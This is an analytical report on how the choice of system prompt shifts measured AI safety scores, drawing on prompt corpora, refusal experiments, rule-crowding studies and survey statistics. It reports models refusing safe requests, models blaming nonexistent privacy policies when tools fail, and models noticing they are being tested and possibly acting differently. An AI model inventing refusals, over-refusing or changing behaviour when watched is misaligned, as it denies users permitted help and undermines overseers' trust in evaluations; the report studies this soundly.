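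The messages attached to the revisions are less informative. Of 931 revisions that changed a prompt, only 204 (21.9 per cent) had a message that mentioned the change, and 142 of those said only something like "Tweak prompts". Programmers may have left the prompt out because nearly 60 per cent of prompt changes came with a new feature, which they would naturally describe instead. Most of the 62 messages that gave details described improvements to the product's particular task. Two concerned invented answers, and Tafreshipour and colleagues did not need a category for safety.

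Some revisions left contradictions in the prompts. In one project, a developer reduced the size of the code chunks the model was to write from 400 lines to 150, but left a later instruction to write the next 400 lines. Another prompt included instructions to write chapters of a meaningful length and to keep it short. The researchers used a language model to flag 205 possible contradictions and confirmed 15, or about 1 per cent of the changes, though the model may have missed others.

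Prompts in these histories also tend to grow. Developers added something 440 times and removed something 129 times, and they most often changed instructions and limits on how to carry out the task. A small product that survives and is maintained may therefore end up with a fairly detailed prompt. But the researchers found usable changes in only 243 of the 1,568 projects they started with. Many developers may write a prompt once and leave it alone, though the software for finding prompts could also have missed some changes.

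These projects are probably better run than most small deployments, since each had at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of activity. Tafreshipour and colleagues also dropped prompts of fewer than 15 words, because many were fragments or offered little to analyse, such as "You are a helpful assistant". That is reasonable for a study of revisions, but it again excludes very short prompts that are in real use.

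None of this proves that large vendors are more careful, because most of their revision histories are private. Flagship prompts can also be improvised, as Grok's was in 2025 when someone at xAI changed it without authorisation.

### The sources side by side

The table shows what each study covers. The averages for protective and problematic entries, and the 4,080-word mean, are calculated from the studies' own totals.

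| | Patsakis and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Basmov and colleagues | Mu and colleagues | Tafreshipour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 62 vendors, many well known | makers of 88 commercial products | programmers with public Python code | makers of custom GPTs and HuggingChat assistants | developers of popular public projects |
| Sample | 407 files | 88 prompts | 57,640 prompts | 1,864 prompts | 1,262 changes |
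| Text counted | system prompts and fragments | system prompts | all fixed text in a request | system prompts | prompt text found in code |
| Length | mean of about 4,080 words | over 30,000 characters on average in 2025 | graph only | no figure | no figure |
| Rules per prompt | no figure | 27 protective, 0.8 problematic | 2.28 constraints | 5.1 guardrails | no figure |
| Prompts with no rules | no figure | 1 of 88 has no protective instruction | 27.4% have no constraint | removed | no figure |
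| Safety content | 5.4% of words | about 60% of products address unsafe requests | no category | no figure | no category |
| Main omissions | products whose prompts nobody has leaked | products whose prompts nobody has leaked | private code, other languages, most agents | prompts without guardrails, very long prompts | prompts under 15 words, small projects |

The two studies of commercial products found fairly similar prompt lengths. At about six characters per word, 30,000 characters is 5,000 words, close to the mean for chat assistants in the other corpus. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies had used separate sources, because 47 of Lin and colleagues' 88 prompts come from collections that Patsakis and colleagues also used.

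The row on rules doesn't support a direct comparison between flagship products and the rest, because protective instructions, constraints and guardrails are different things. A prompt could have ten of one and none of another, so the figures of 27 and 2.28 don't show that flagship prompts have twelve times as many rules.

GitHub prompts with at least one constraint contain about 3.1 constraints on average (2.28 / 0.726). The custom assistants in RealGuardrails average 5.1 guardrails, even though a guardrail is defined more narrowly and excludes matters of tone. The comparison is loose, and part of the gap may come from how finely each team split up the text. Even so, the RealGuardrails prompts are probably more elaborate than the average prompt in public code, so a tester who used them to represent the long tail would overstate how constrained its prompts are.

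In the chat prompts of the flagship corpus, 31.7 per cent of the direct commands are negative, and about 31 per cent of the GitHub prompts have at least one negative instruction. These figures match only by coincidence. The first is a share of commands and the second a share of prompts, so they don't show that the two groups use prohibitions equally often.

The row on safety content matters most for a safety test, but it has no figures for smaller deployers. Somebody could fill it by applying the audit by Lin and colleagues to a random sample of the public GitHub prompts.

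### Do smaller deployers really write tersely?

Smaller deployers' prompts are short by the standard of flagship products, at least in public code. A prompt with about seven blocks, one of them often just a slot for data, can't come close to thousands of words unless its blocks are extraordinarily long. The filters in the other studies also suggest this, since two research teams found enough very simple prompts to need a rule for removing them.

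But the bike shop's two-sentence prompt is not typical. Most of the GitHub prompts have at least one constraint, about one in seven has five or more, and many specify the form of the answer in some detail. These prompts are short rather than careless. A developer whose software only sorts invoices may need just four sentences, and adding three thousand words about web searches and memory would make the prompt worse.

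Smaller deployers can also get a long prompt without writing one. Patsakis and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the five-word sequences in the prompt of RooCode, a coding assistant, also appear in Cline's. This overlap is expected because RooCode is an open-source offshoot of Cline, but half of the sequences in a prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy also appear in Cline's. A team of two could adapt an existing prompt in an afternoon. Its prompt would then resemble a flagship prompt in length and content, but the team would have no specialists to maintain it. Basmov and colleagues did not study agents like these, so their figures probably understate the number of long prompts among small deployers.

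Flagship prompts differ least from those of smaller deployers in how they handle safety. Some commercial products have very short prompts, about 40 per cent of the audited ones have no instruction on unsafe requests, and a few have instructions that make the product less safe. A small deployer who writes one clear sentence about people in distress covers something that some well-known products omit. The average flagship prompt very probably has more safety text than the average small deployer's, but the two groups must overlap, and nobody has measured by how much.

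Public code is not enough to establish what prompts private deployments use. A bank's help desk may have a long prompt that lawyers have revised several times, while an internal tool at the same bank may have a one-line prompt. Basmov and colleagues acknowledge that company projects may have a different mix of prompts. Their GitHub collection also doesn't show whether anyone uses a given project, so it counts a student's exercise the same as a product with ten thousand customers.

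Many small deployers' prompts aren't in code. The owner of the bike shop would probably type her two sentences into the settings page of a chat service she rents by the month, and the company that runs it would store them in its database. Before sending the request to the model, the company may add its own instructions, perhaps including rules about abuse and self-harm, which she may never see. Her bot's full prompt could then be much longer than the part she wrote, and thousands of other shops would share most of it.

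## Finding out how prompt differences change safety scores

An unusual sample biases a test result only if the features that make it unusual affect the behaviour being measured. Flagship prompts differ from the bike shop's prompt in many ways, most of which, such as the assistant's name, probably don't affect whether the model helps someone poison a neighbour. Four differences might matter. Flagship prompts are more likely to contain explicit safety rules, they may word those rules more precisely, they often contain more rules in total, and they are much longer, mostly because of text about tools. Researchers have run experiments on the first three differences, but hardly any on the fourth.

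### Explicit safety rules

Developers have known since at least 2023 that safety instructions can make a model more cautious but somewhat less useful. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) recommended a four-sentence safety prompt for the first model from the French company Mistral. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.84 to 6.58. The paper gives no refusal rate without the prompt, so the size of the safety gain is unknown.

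Gupta and Tanwisuth have since run a much larger experiment. They wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority:

- Answer: help directly when possible
- Refuse: put preventing harm first
- Clarify: ask when the user's intent is unclear
- Evidence: don't answer without enough information
- Hierarchy: follow the highest-ranking instructions
- Source Isolation: treat quoted or retrieved text as information, not as orders
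- Safe Help: offer a safe alternative
- Transform: summarise or classify harmful text without acting on it

Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level, which makes 72 prompts. Ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) received the same 850 requests, 600 unsafe and 250 safe, under every prompt. Three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a much smaller set.

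Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated discriminability (d′) and the refusal criterion (c, which is lower when a model refuses more) for every combination of model, family and clarity level. To avoid infinite values, they added 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total.

The priority in the prompt changed how readily the models refused. All 13 had a lower c under the Refuse prompts (0.302 on average) than under the Answer prompts (0.553). The effect on d′ was smaller and less consistent. d′ was highest under the Answer prompts (2.46) and lowest under the Evidence prompts (2.25).

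To see what these numbers mean for users, we can turn the formulas for d′ and c around and solve for the shares of unsafe (H) and safe (FA) requests refused:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(FA) = −d′/2 − c

A model with the average values for the Answer prompts would refuse about 75 per cent of unsafe requests and 3.7 per cent of safe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth don't give a separate d′ for the Refuse prompts, but if it was near the overall average of 2.37, the rates would be about 81 and 6.9 per cent. The Refuse prompts would then stop roughly a quarter of the unsafe requests that got past the Answer prompts, and nearly double the refusals of safe ones.

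The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth report partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains once the effects of the other factors are set aside. For c, it was 0.94 for the model and 0.29 for the prompt family. For d′, it was 0.91 and 0.08. This partly supports the idea that training determines most refusals and almost any prompt will do for a test. But the 13 models range from one with four billion parameters to frontier models, so large differences between them are unsurprising. Every prompt in the experiment also has fewer than 50 words, so a longer flagship prompt could have a larger effect.

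Mock and colleagues' study on teenagers suggests that a more specific safety prompt has a larger effect. Their added prompt, based on OpenAI's principles for users under 18, cut failures by more than two-fifths, and all 18 chatbots improved. It worked best on behaviour that it named. It told models to avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, and failures on these two criteria fell by 81 and 72 per cent. Failures on help with substance misuse fell from 56 to 22 per cent. The instructions that Mock and colleagues list don't include diagnosis, and even with the prompt, the chatbots failed the criteria on mental health diagnosis and medical diagnosis 60 and 66 per cent of the time.

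The prompt told models to direct teenagers in immediate danger to crisis support, but it didn't reduce failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk. Such an instruction can't help much if the model doesn't detect the danger. Many of the improved responses were still only partly adequate. On emotional dependence, the share of responses that partly met the criterion rose from 42 to 67 per cent.

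The added prompt also changed which chatbot had the lowest failure rate, from GPT-6.1 Sol (14.0 per cent) to Muse Spark 1.3 (7.5 per cent). The prompt both gave rules and stated that the user was a teenager, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Safety rules can cause errors as well as prevent them. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) reports an experiment with four models that used tools. When a tool failed, for instance while retrieving a medical record, a model sometimes blamed a privacy policy that didn't exist. The models almost never invented such refusals under a neutral system prompt, but all four did so more often when the prompt used safety language. A test with flagship prompts might count these as false refusals, or even credit the model for being cautious.

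### A study that seems to disagree

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports that safety instructions barely changed models' internal processing. Usama and Chang gave 17 open-weight models 100 questions, both without a system prompt and with each of 20 system prompts. They compared the internal activity at every layer with and without the prompt, using a similarity score from 0 to 1, and counted a layer as changed if the score fell below 0.95.

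Prompts that assigned a persona changed 50.3 per cent of layers on average, and prompts that specified a format changed 44.5 per cent. Safety prompts changed 7.3 per cent, hardly more than the 4.9 per cent for minimal instructions. Usama and Chang also found that safety prompts and a prompt telling the model it had no restrictions affected the layers in almost the same pattern. They conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them.

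We can't infer much about refusals from that conclusion, because the 100 questions were general ones about facts, reasoning and writing. An instruction to refuse harmful requests doesn't apply to harmless questions, whereas an instruction to talk like a Shakespearean actor affects every answer. Usama and Chang measured internal activity and the similarity of the output texts, not refusal rates. They acknowledge that a refusal may need only a small internal change. Their safety prompts averaged 15 tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process), so the study doesn't cover anything like a flagship's safety policy.

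The finding on personas may be more relevant to smaller deployers, because many short prompts consist of little more than a persona, such as "You are the help assistant for Marlow Street Bikes." If personas change so much of a model's processing, they might also change how it handles harmful requests, but this study didn't test that.

### Precision of wording

Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment used prompts that state the same priority at three levels of precision. A vague prompt only names the priority, for example "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt adds conditions, such as refusing requests that seek harmful, illegal or abusive actions. An explicit prompt with fallback also includes instructions for uncertain cases.

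The table gives the averages across models and families. The last two columns are calculated from d′ and c with the formulas above.

| Clarity | c | d′ | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 | 75.0% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 | 77.0% | 5.4% |
| Explicit with fallback | 0.363 | 2.41 | 80.0% | 5.8% |

The percentages describe a hypothetical model with average values of d′ and c, so they would differ somewhat from the average of the 13 models' rates. Clearer prompts made models more likely to refuse. The change in c was statistically significant at each step, but the small differences in d′ were not. A tester who used only precisely worded prompts would therefore report fewer failures on harmful requests than one who used vague prompts, even though the models were no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

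The same shift in c has a smaller effect, in percentage points, on a model that discriminates well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′ in the experiment, about 4.1. For a model with a d′ of 4, moving c from 0.506 to 0.363 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 93.2 to 94.9 per cent and false refusals from 0.6 to 0.9 per cent. Even this small change would remove a quarter of the failures to refuse unsafe requests.

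Precision may not be the cause of the change. None of the 24 vague prompts contains the word "refuse" or "decline", but at least one fallback prompt in seven of the eight families does. For example, the vague Answer prompts only encourage the model to be helpful, while one fallback version also tells it to refuse clearly harmful requests. The fallback prompts are also longer and contain more instructions. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a deployer writes a fuller prompt, but not whether clearer wording alone would have had the same effect.

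The evidence for frontier models is thin because they received only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest, and the 28 that all models shared include only eight unsafe ones. Under a single prompt, one changed response moves the refusal rate on unsafe requests by 12.5 points, more than twice the average effect of clarity. Pooling several prompts helps, but the requests still cover the same kinds of harm. The main result doesn't depend on these models, since clarity also changed c but not d′ in the ten models tested on all 850 requests.

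The automatic labels are imperfect too. One human rater checked 105 responses, all from the frontier models, and agreed with the label on 72. The labels matched 18 of the 21 responses the rater considered refusals, but only 5 of the 27 the rater considered safe help. Six of those 27 had been labelled refusals, which raises the measured refusal rate. Gupta and Tanwisuth also ran every model without a system prompt but left those runs out of the clarity analysis, so the table has no row for deployers who use no system prompt.

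### Number of rules

Models follow each rule in a prompt less reliably as the number of rules grows, which could cancel some of the benefit of explicit safety rules. Mu and colleagues showed this in 2025 using a prompt for a text adventure game based on *Monkey Island*. They added between 1 and 20 guardrails that didn't conflict, each requiring the model to output a set text under a certain condition. They then sent five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, messages that triggered those conditions without trying to trick the models, with 100 trials at each setting. The models could handle a few guardrails, but their pass rates approached zero as the number rose to 20.

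Newer models can handle more rules, but they also fail when given enough of them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules at once, such as using a certain word, avoiding another or writing an exact number of paragraphs. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
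|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

These figures overstate the decline for any single rule. If a model follows each of N rules with probability q, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability q^N. Under that assumption, Sonnet 5's results imply a q of 99.4 per cent with 10 rules, 98.6 per cent with 20 and 96.5 per cent with 40. With 80 rules, none of its 160 essays followed every rule, so q had probably fallen below about 95 per cent. It fell even though the average rule in Eliav's longer lists was easier. But a tester usually cares whether the model follows the one rule that applies to a harmful request, and these figures suggest it usually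 would.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) separates the length of the list from the number of rules being checked. In its statistical model, the cost of having m rules is

M(m) = λ + κ log₂ m

so every doubling costs about the same. Going from 2 rules to 16 costs as much as going from 16 to 128. If this also holds for system prompts, the third and fourth rules that a small deployer adds do as much damage to the existing ones as the thirty-third to sixty-fourth rules in a flagship prompt.

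*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) also points out that nothing alerts the deployer when a model drops an instruction. It tested a remedy in which a language model rewrites the list of instructions, merging duplicates and stating which rule takes priority when two conflict. This helped weaker models a lot, but the strongest ones did no better or slightly worse. Specialists who maintain a flagship prompt may do similar tidying by hand, so its rules might work better than the same number of rules that a small team has added one at a time.

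The position of the rules also matters. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 points and lowered the share that Gemini Flash followed by 8.7 points. Many of the developers whose prompts are in public code put all their instructions in the user's message. A tester who moves those instructions to the system prompt changes the deployment, and whether this raises or lowers the share of rules followed depends on the model.

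None of these experiments used safety rules. A program can check whether an essay contains a forbidden word, but a rule about people in distress requires judgement, and models have also had safety training that may reinforce it. In Eliav's test, every rule applied to every essay, while most rules in a flagship prompt are irrelevant to any given request. The rule about song lyrics, for example, has no bearing on a reply to someone who wants to hurt themselves. The experiments therefore show that crowding can weaken a rule, but they don't measure how much it weakens safety rules.

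### Length and tool text

The leaked Claude prompts average perhaps 27,000 tokens, mostly about tools. No published experiment seems to have added or removed only the tool text and measured how responses to harmful requests changed.

The closest evidence on prompt length is a second experiment by Eliav. Eliav gave models between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens from an encyclopaedia of an invented world, then asked questions about it. With up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98 per cent of the factual questions correctly. A model can therefore find a safety rule in the middle of a flagship prompt, at least when asked about that rule.

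But longer texts made models less willing to answer some questions. When the question contained a false claim, such as the wrong size for a star, Claude Haiku refused 0 per cent of the time with 2,000 tokens, 14 per cent with 16,000 and 70 per cent with 64,000. Gemini Flash almost never refused at these lengths. Most refusals were about insufficient information rather than danger, but a careless judge might count the two together. Tool descriptions, unlike encyclopaedia entries, are also instructions. A prompt full of commands to search, run and edit might make a model more inclined to act, or it might not affect refusals at all.

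### Whether a familiar prompt hides the test

A flagship prompt could also change a score by making the test look like real use. Models sometimes recognise tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study from OpenAI, found that a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples in alignment tests, compared with 0.018 per cent in real traffic.

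*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A prompt that made the model less suspicious that it was being tested could therefore raise or lower the measured unsafe-response rate.

A prompt may not be able to do this alone. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. A system prompt is part of the environment, so it can't disguise a request that nobody would make in ordinary use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models judged whether they were being evaluated. Suspicion was lowest with a system prompt stating that they were talking to real users,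 but the rates were still between 15 and 55 per cent. With an empty system prompt, they were similar or higher.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with product prompts. The team ran simulated coding tasks inside the real software of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, so the model received the product's own system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders. Another copy of the model then compared the transcript with one from real use and picked the more realistic of the two. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it picked the simulation in 21 per cent of comparisons, up from 9 per cent. For GPT-5.5, the figure rose from 0.1 to 3 per cent. The gains for the other three models were small and could be due to chance. The models voiced suspicion roughly as often as before.

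Since the prompt, tools and reminders all changed together, we don't know whether the prompt contributed anything. Nobody seems to have tested a recognisable product prompt by itself. Ahlqvist and colleagues also paired each model with its own vendor's software. Giving ChatGPT's prompt to a Claude model might make the model more suspicious.

### How the effects compare with judge wording

A five-point difference in safety scores between two system prompts may be smaller than the difference caused by rewording the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them using 12 wordings of the instructions. Although the responses and the definition of harm stayed the same, DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent,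 a spread of 24.2 points. The spread averaged 13.4 points across the six models but was only 2.1 for GPT-4.1.

| What changed | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vague to explicit-with-fallback prompts (Gupta and Tanwisuth) | unsafe requests refused | about 75% → 80% |
| Answer to Refuse prompts (Gupta and Tanwisuth) | unsafe requests refused | about 75% → 81% |
| No prompt to a teen-safety prompt (Mock and colleagues) | safety criteria failed | 43.3% → 24.9% |
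| No prompt to claude.ai's prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | unsafe responses | 5.33% → 0.47% |
| Judge's instructions, same responses (Zhang) | harmful responses | spread of 13.4 points on average |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it gives the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 results, which is naturally larger than the difference between two averages. Still, a tester who compares one laboratory's score for a flagship prompt with another laboratory's score for a short prompt could easily mistake a difference between judges for an effect of the prompt.

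Most of the variation Zhang found comes from copyright. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate for the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points depending on the judge's wording. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't vary. Since copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, it contributes up to 9.9 points to the spread in the overall rate, while all the other categories together contribute less than 3. This complicates testing of flagship prompts, because Anthropic has recently given claude.ai detailed new instructions on subjects including copyright. The prompt and the judge may both have large effects on the scores for the same requests, so a tester should report copyright separately.

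Using the same judge for both system prompts removes much of the problem, since a strict judge will be strict about both sets of responses. But if a flagship prompt makes the model decline a request and then offer safer information, while a short prompt produces plain refusals, one judge may penalise the first kind of response and another may not. A tester can easily check for this by judging the same responses again with two or three other wordings of the judge's prompt.

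### Which way the bias runs

For harmful requests that a flagship prompt specifically addresses, that prompt will probably make a model look safer than most small deployers' prompts would. Crowding is unlikely to reverse this. Suppose a hypothetical model gives unsafe responses to 6 per cent of harmful requests, and a rule prevents 80 per cent of these whenever the model follows it. If the model followed the rule as reliably as Eliav's figures imply for Sonnet 5, the unsafe-response rate would fall to about 1.2 per cent with 10 rules in the prompt and about 1.4 per cent with 40. The crowded prompt would be as bad as one without the rule only if the rule failed almost every time.

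This reasoning doesn't extend to every harm or every flagship prompt. Many of the commercial products that Lin and colleagues audited have no instruction on unsafe requests, so their prompts may have the drawbacks of length and crowding without the benefit of a safety instruction. A prompt that lowers the unsafe-response rate may also raise the false-refusal rate, so the direction of the bias can differ even within one test. The tester therefore has to measure the bias for each kind of harm and each model.

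No published study seems to have given one model the same harmful requests under a flagship prompt and under a typical short prompt. Anthropic compares a flagship prompt with no prompt. *PsychoSafe* (2026) comes closer by comparing no prompt, a generic helpful-assistant prompt and a dedicated safety prompt on the same models. The safety prompt reduced compliance with harmful requests, but it isn't a flagship prompt. *RefusalBench* (2026) repeats a set of biology requests with no system prompt and with several short ones, including one that ends "When in doubt, refuse." The same design would work with a flagship prompt added.

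Four conditions would be enough to separate the effect of the safety rules from that of the surrounding text. The figures here are invented unsafe-response rates:

| | Without the safety rules | With the safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Short role prompt | 6% | 2% |
| Same prompt plus the flagship's other text | 5% | 2.5% |

The total bias from testing with the flagship prompt is 2.5 − 6 = −3.5 points. The safety rules lower the rate by 4 points in the short prompt but by only 2.5 in the long one, so the other text in the long prompt weakens their effect by 1.5 points. In the long conditions, testers should connect the tools that the text describes.

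The total bias is much easier to detect than the weakening. With 600 harmful requests in each condition, the total bias of 3.5 points is about three times its standard error, if we treat the runs as independent. The weakening of 1.5 points is only about one standard error, and the tester would need roughly 2,400 requests in each condition to reach two standard errors. Comparing the responses request by request would reduce the number of requests needed, because some requests are hard for a model under any prompt. A tester with a small budget could therefore find out which way a flagship prompt shifts the score, but probably not which part of the prompt is responsible.

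## Building a test sample and reporting the result

To estimate the unsafe-response rate for a target population, a tester needs prompts from every kind of deployment in that population. Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate a national average from a few thousand households. They divide the population into groups, sample at random within each group, and weight the results by the groups' real sizes. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) recommends random sampling for AI evaluation too.

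### Drawing the prompts

The tester should finish the first two steps before seeing any results.

1. Define the groups. Deployments belong in different groups if they differ in something likely to affect the model's response to harmful requests, such as the type of product, the language or the presence of safety rules. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026), a method for testing AI products, recommends choosing these characteristics with an expert in the field. Flagship prompts form one group. Language is easy to overlook: in the GitHub collection by Basmov and colleagues, about 8 per cent of prompts contain no English at all.
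2. Give each group a weight that fits the chosen target population, such as its share of harmful requests or of deployments. The weight doesn't depend on how many prompts the tester draws. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) applies the same rule to samples of graded responses. A tester might take 50 of 60 prompts from a group with half the weight, because prompts in that group vary more, but the group still counts for half.
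3. Draw prompts at random within each group. The flagship group may be small enough to test in full. For smaller deployers, the GitHub collection is the most practical source, and it records where each prompt came from and when it last changed. If each deployment is to count equally, the tester should use the version that keeps duplicates.
4. Leave the prompts as they are, including spelling mistakes, contradictions and prompts of five words. One prompt in the GitHub collection tells the model to play a suggestive girl called Sophia "without ever hinting that you are an AI". A tester might be tempted to drop or repair it, but real users may be talking to Sophia. Filters like those behind RealGuardrails would also remove many of the tersest prompts. The only necessary edit is to fill slots that the software normally fills, such as a customer's name or a retrieved document.
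5. Include an empty system prompt. It gives all the groups a common reference point and allows comparison with published results such as Anthropic's. It should have a weight in the overall rate only if the target population includes deployments without a system prompt. When a developer has put the instructions in the user's message, the tester should leave them there.
6. Run identical requests under every prompt, with the same model version, settings and judge. The tester should also send them at nearly the same time, as Wang and colleagues did, in case the vendor updates the model. Some requests will look odd in some deployments, since few people ask a bike shop about nerve agents. The tester can add requests suited to each product but should report those results separately.

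To get the overall rate, the tester multiplies each group's average rate by the group's weight and adds the results. A simple average within a group assumes that every prompt in it had the same chance of selection. If long prompts were twice as likely to be drawn as short ones, each long prompt should count half as much.

Kawano and colleagues show how non-random selection can bias an estimate. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated every response from a language model. They drew samples in which responses that users rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then calculated average satisfaction as though the samples were random. Larger samples were just as biased, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true average much less than 95 per cent of the time. Downloading more leaked prompts could likewise make a biased estimate look more precise.

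A random sample from the GitHub collection represents only the prompts in that collection, which all come from public Python code. Applying the results to private deployments requires a further assumption, which the tester should state. To avoid this assumption, the tester could ask randomly chosen businesses for their prompts and offer each a free safety test in return. Many would refuse, and those that agreed might be more careful than average, but the sample would at least include some small businesses, such as bike shops.

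### Why reweighting can't replace a missing group

If a tester has only flagship prompts, giving more weight to those that most resemble small deployers' prompts can't make up for kinds of prompts missing from the sample. Pollsters use a similar correction when too few young people answer a survey, counting each young respondent more heavily. This works if the young people who answered resemble those who didn't, but it's impossible if nobody under 30 answered.

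The missing condition, which Mercer (2017) calls positivity, is that the sample must not systematically leave out any kind of unit whose outcomes differ from the rest. Reweighting also requires exchangeability, meaning that the researcher has measured everything related to both inclusion in the sample and the outcome. Flagship prompts could easily fail both conditions. A tester could give extra weight to the shortest ones, but even a short flagship prompt may come from a specialist team that has tested it on thousands of conversations. The bike shop's prompt has had no such testing, and weighting by length doesn't correct for that difference.

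*On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018) explains that only subjective belief can support extending results to units that had no chance of entering the sample. The margin of error doesn't reflect this problem. *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* points out that when a key assumption fails, a large weighted sample can be off by 10 percentage points and still have a standard error close to zero. The simplest solution is to narrow the claim. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) relays a recommendation to exclude groups that couldn't have entered the sample from the population under study. A tester with only flagship prompts would then report a result for flagship products only.

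### Bounds on the overall rate

A tester who still wants to describe the whole target population can calculate the lowest and highest overall rates that fit the data. Suppose flagship prompts cover 30 per cent of the target population and have an unsafe-response rate of 2 per cent. They contribute 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. The other 70 per cent of the population could have any rate from 0 to 100 per cent, so

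lowest rate = 0.6%

highest rate = 0.6% + 70% = 70.6%

Suppose the tester adds a sample of small public-facing assistants, which make up another 50 per cent of the population and have a rate of 8 per cent. They add 4 points to the overall rate, which must now lie between 4.6 and 24.6 per cent because 20 per cent of the population remains uncovered. The width of the range always equals the uncovered share. Even a modest sample from a large missing group therefore narrows the range a great deal, whereas testing a hundred more flagship prompts would have left it 70 points wide.

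The upper bound is far too pessimistic, because nobody expects a model to give unsafe responses to every harmful request in the uncovered deployments. But lowering it requires an assumption about untested deployments. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) recommends explicitly assuming that the average of the unobserved units differs from the observed average by no more than some amount K. In the example, the covered 80 per cent of the population has an average rate of 5.75 per cent (4.6 / 0.80). If K is 10 points, the uncovered rate is at most 15.75 per cent, and the overall rate lies between 4.6 and about 7.8 per cent. Readers who think 10 points is too optimistic can substitute their own figure.

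The assumption can also be wrong. In a small example from the same paper, six units have a true average of 0.417, but the three sampled units average 0.1, so the other three must average about 0.73.

Knowing why prompts are missing can narrow the range further. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studies HIV prevalence in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection. Those results were plausibly missing at random, so the researchers could treat the people concerned as similar to the rest and keep the wide bounds only for people whose results were missing for other reasons. In the example, suppose a quarter of the uncovered deployments are small assistants whose prompts the tester lost through a random computer fault. They make up 5 per cent of the population, and the tester can assign them the 8 per cent rate, which adds 0.4 points.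 The range shrinks to between 5 and 20 per cent. The tester couldn't reasonably assign that rate to deployments whose prompts the software failed to extract because they were unusually complicated.

These ranges don't include sampling error. If the 8 per cent rate has a margin of error of 3 points and the flagship rate is exact, the range of 4.6 to 24.6 per cent widens to between 3.1 and 26.1 per cent. The bounds also depend on the groups' weights, which are often estimates too, so it's worth repeating the calculation with other plausible weights.

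Official statistics have the same problem. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), a study of Uruguay's 2023 census, expresses the error from missing people as the share missed multiplied by the difference between those counted and those missed. The difference was large because the people missed were concentrated in vulnerable groups. Leaving out small deployments without safety rules could cause a similar error in a safety test.

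### How many independent prompts the files are worth

The 407 prompts in the corpus of Patsakis and colleagues contain much less information than 407 independently chosen deployments would. Two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, account for 210 of the prompts. One company's prompts often share authors, policies and whole paragraphs, so a model that responds safely under one will probably respond safely under another. Merging near-duplicates reduces the corpus to 370 documents, but documents with different wording can still share a safety policy.

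Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. If every vendor supplies m files, and ρ is the correlation between the unsafe-response rates of two files from the same vendor, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of prompts = number of files / design effect

The 407 files come from 62 vendors, so m averages about 6.6. Nobody has measured ρ for these files. If it is 0.5, the design effect is about 3.8, and the 407 files provide about as much information as 108 independent prompts.

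That figure is too high because the vendors' shares are unequal. When cluster sizes vary, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of files. OpenAI has 113 files and Anthropic has 97. Even if the other 60 vendors shared the remaining 197 files equally, m would be about 56 and the design effect about 28.5, making the whole corpus equivalent to only about 14 independent prompts. With a ρ of 0.1, it would be equivalent to about 63.

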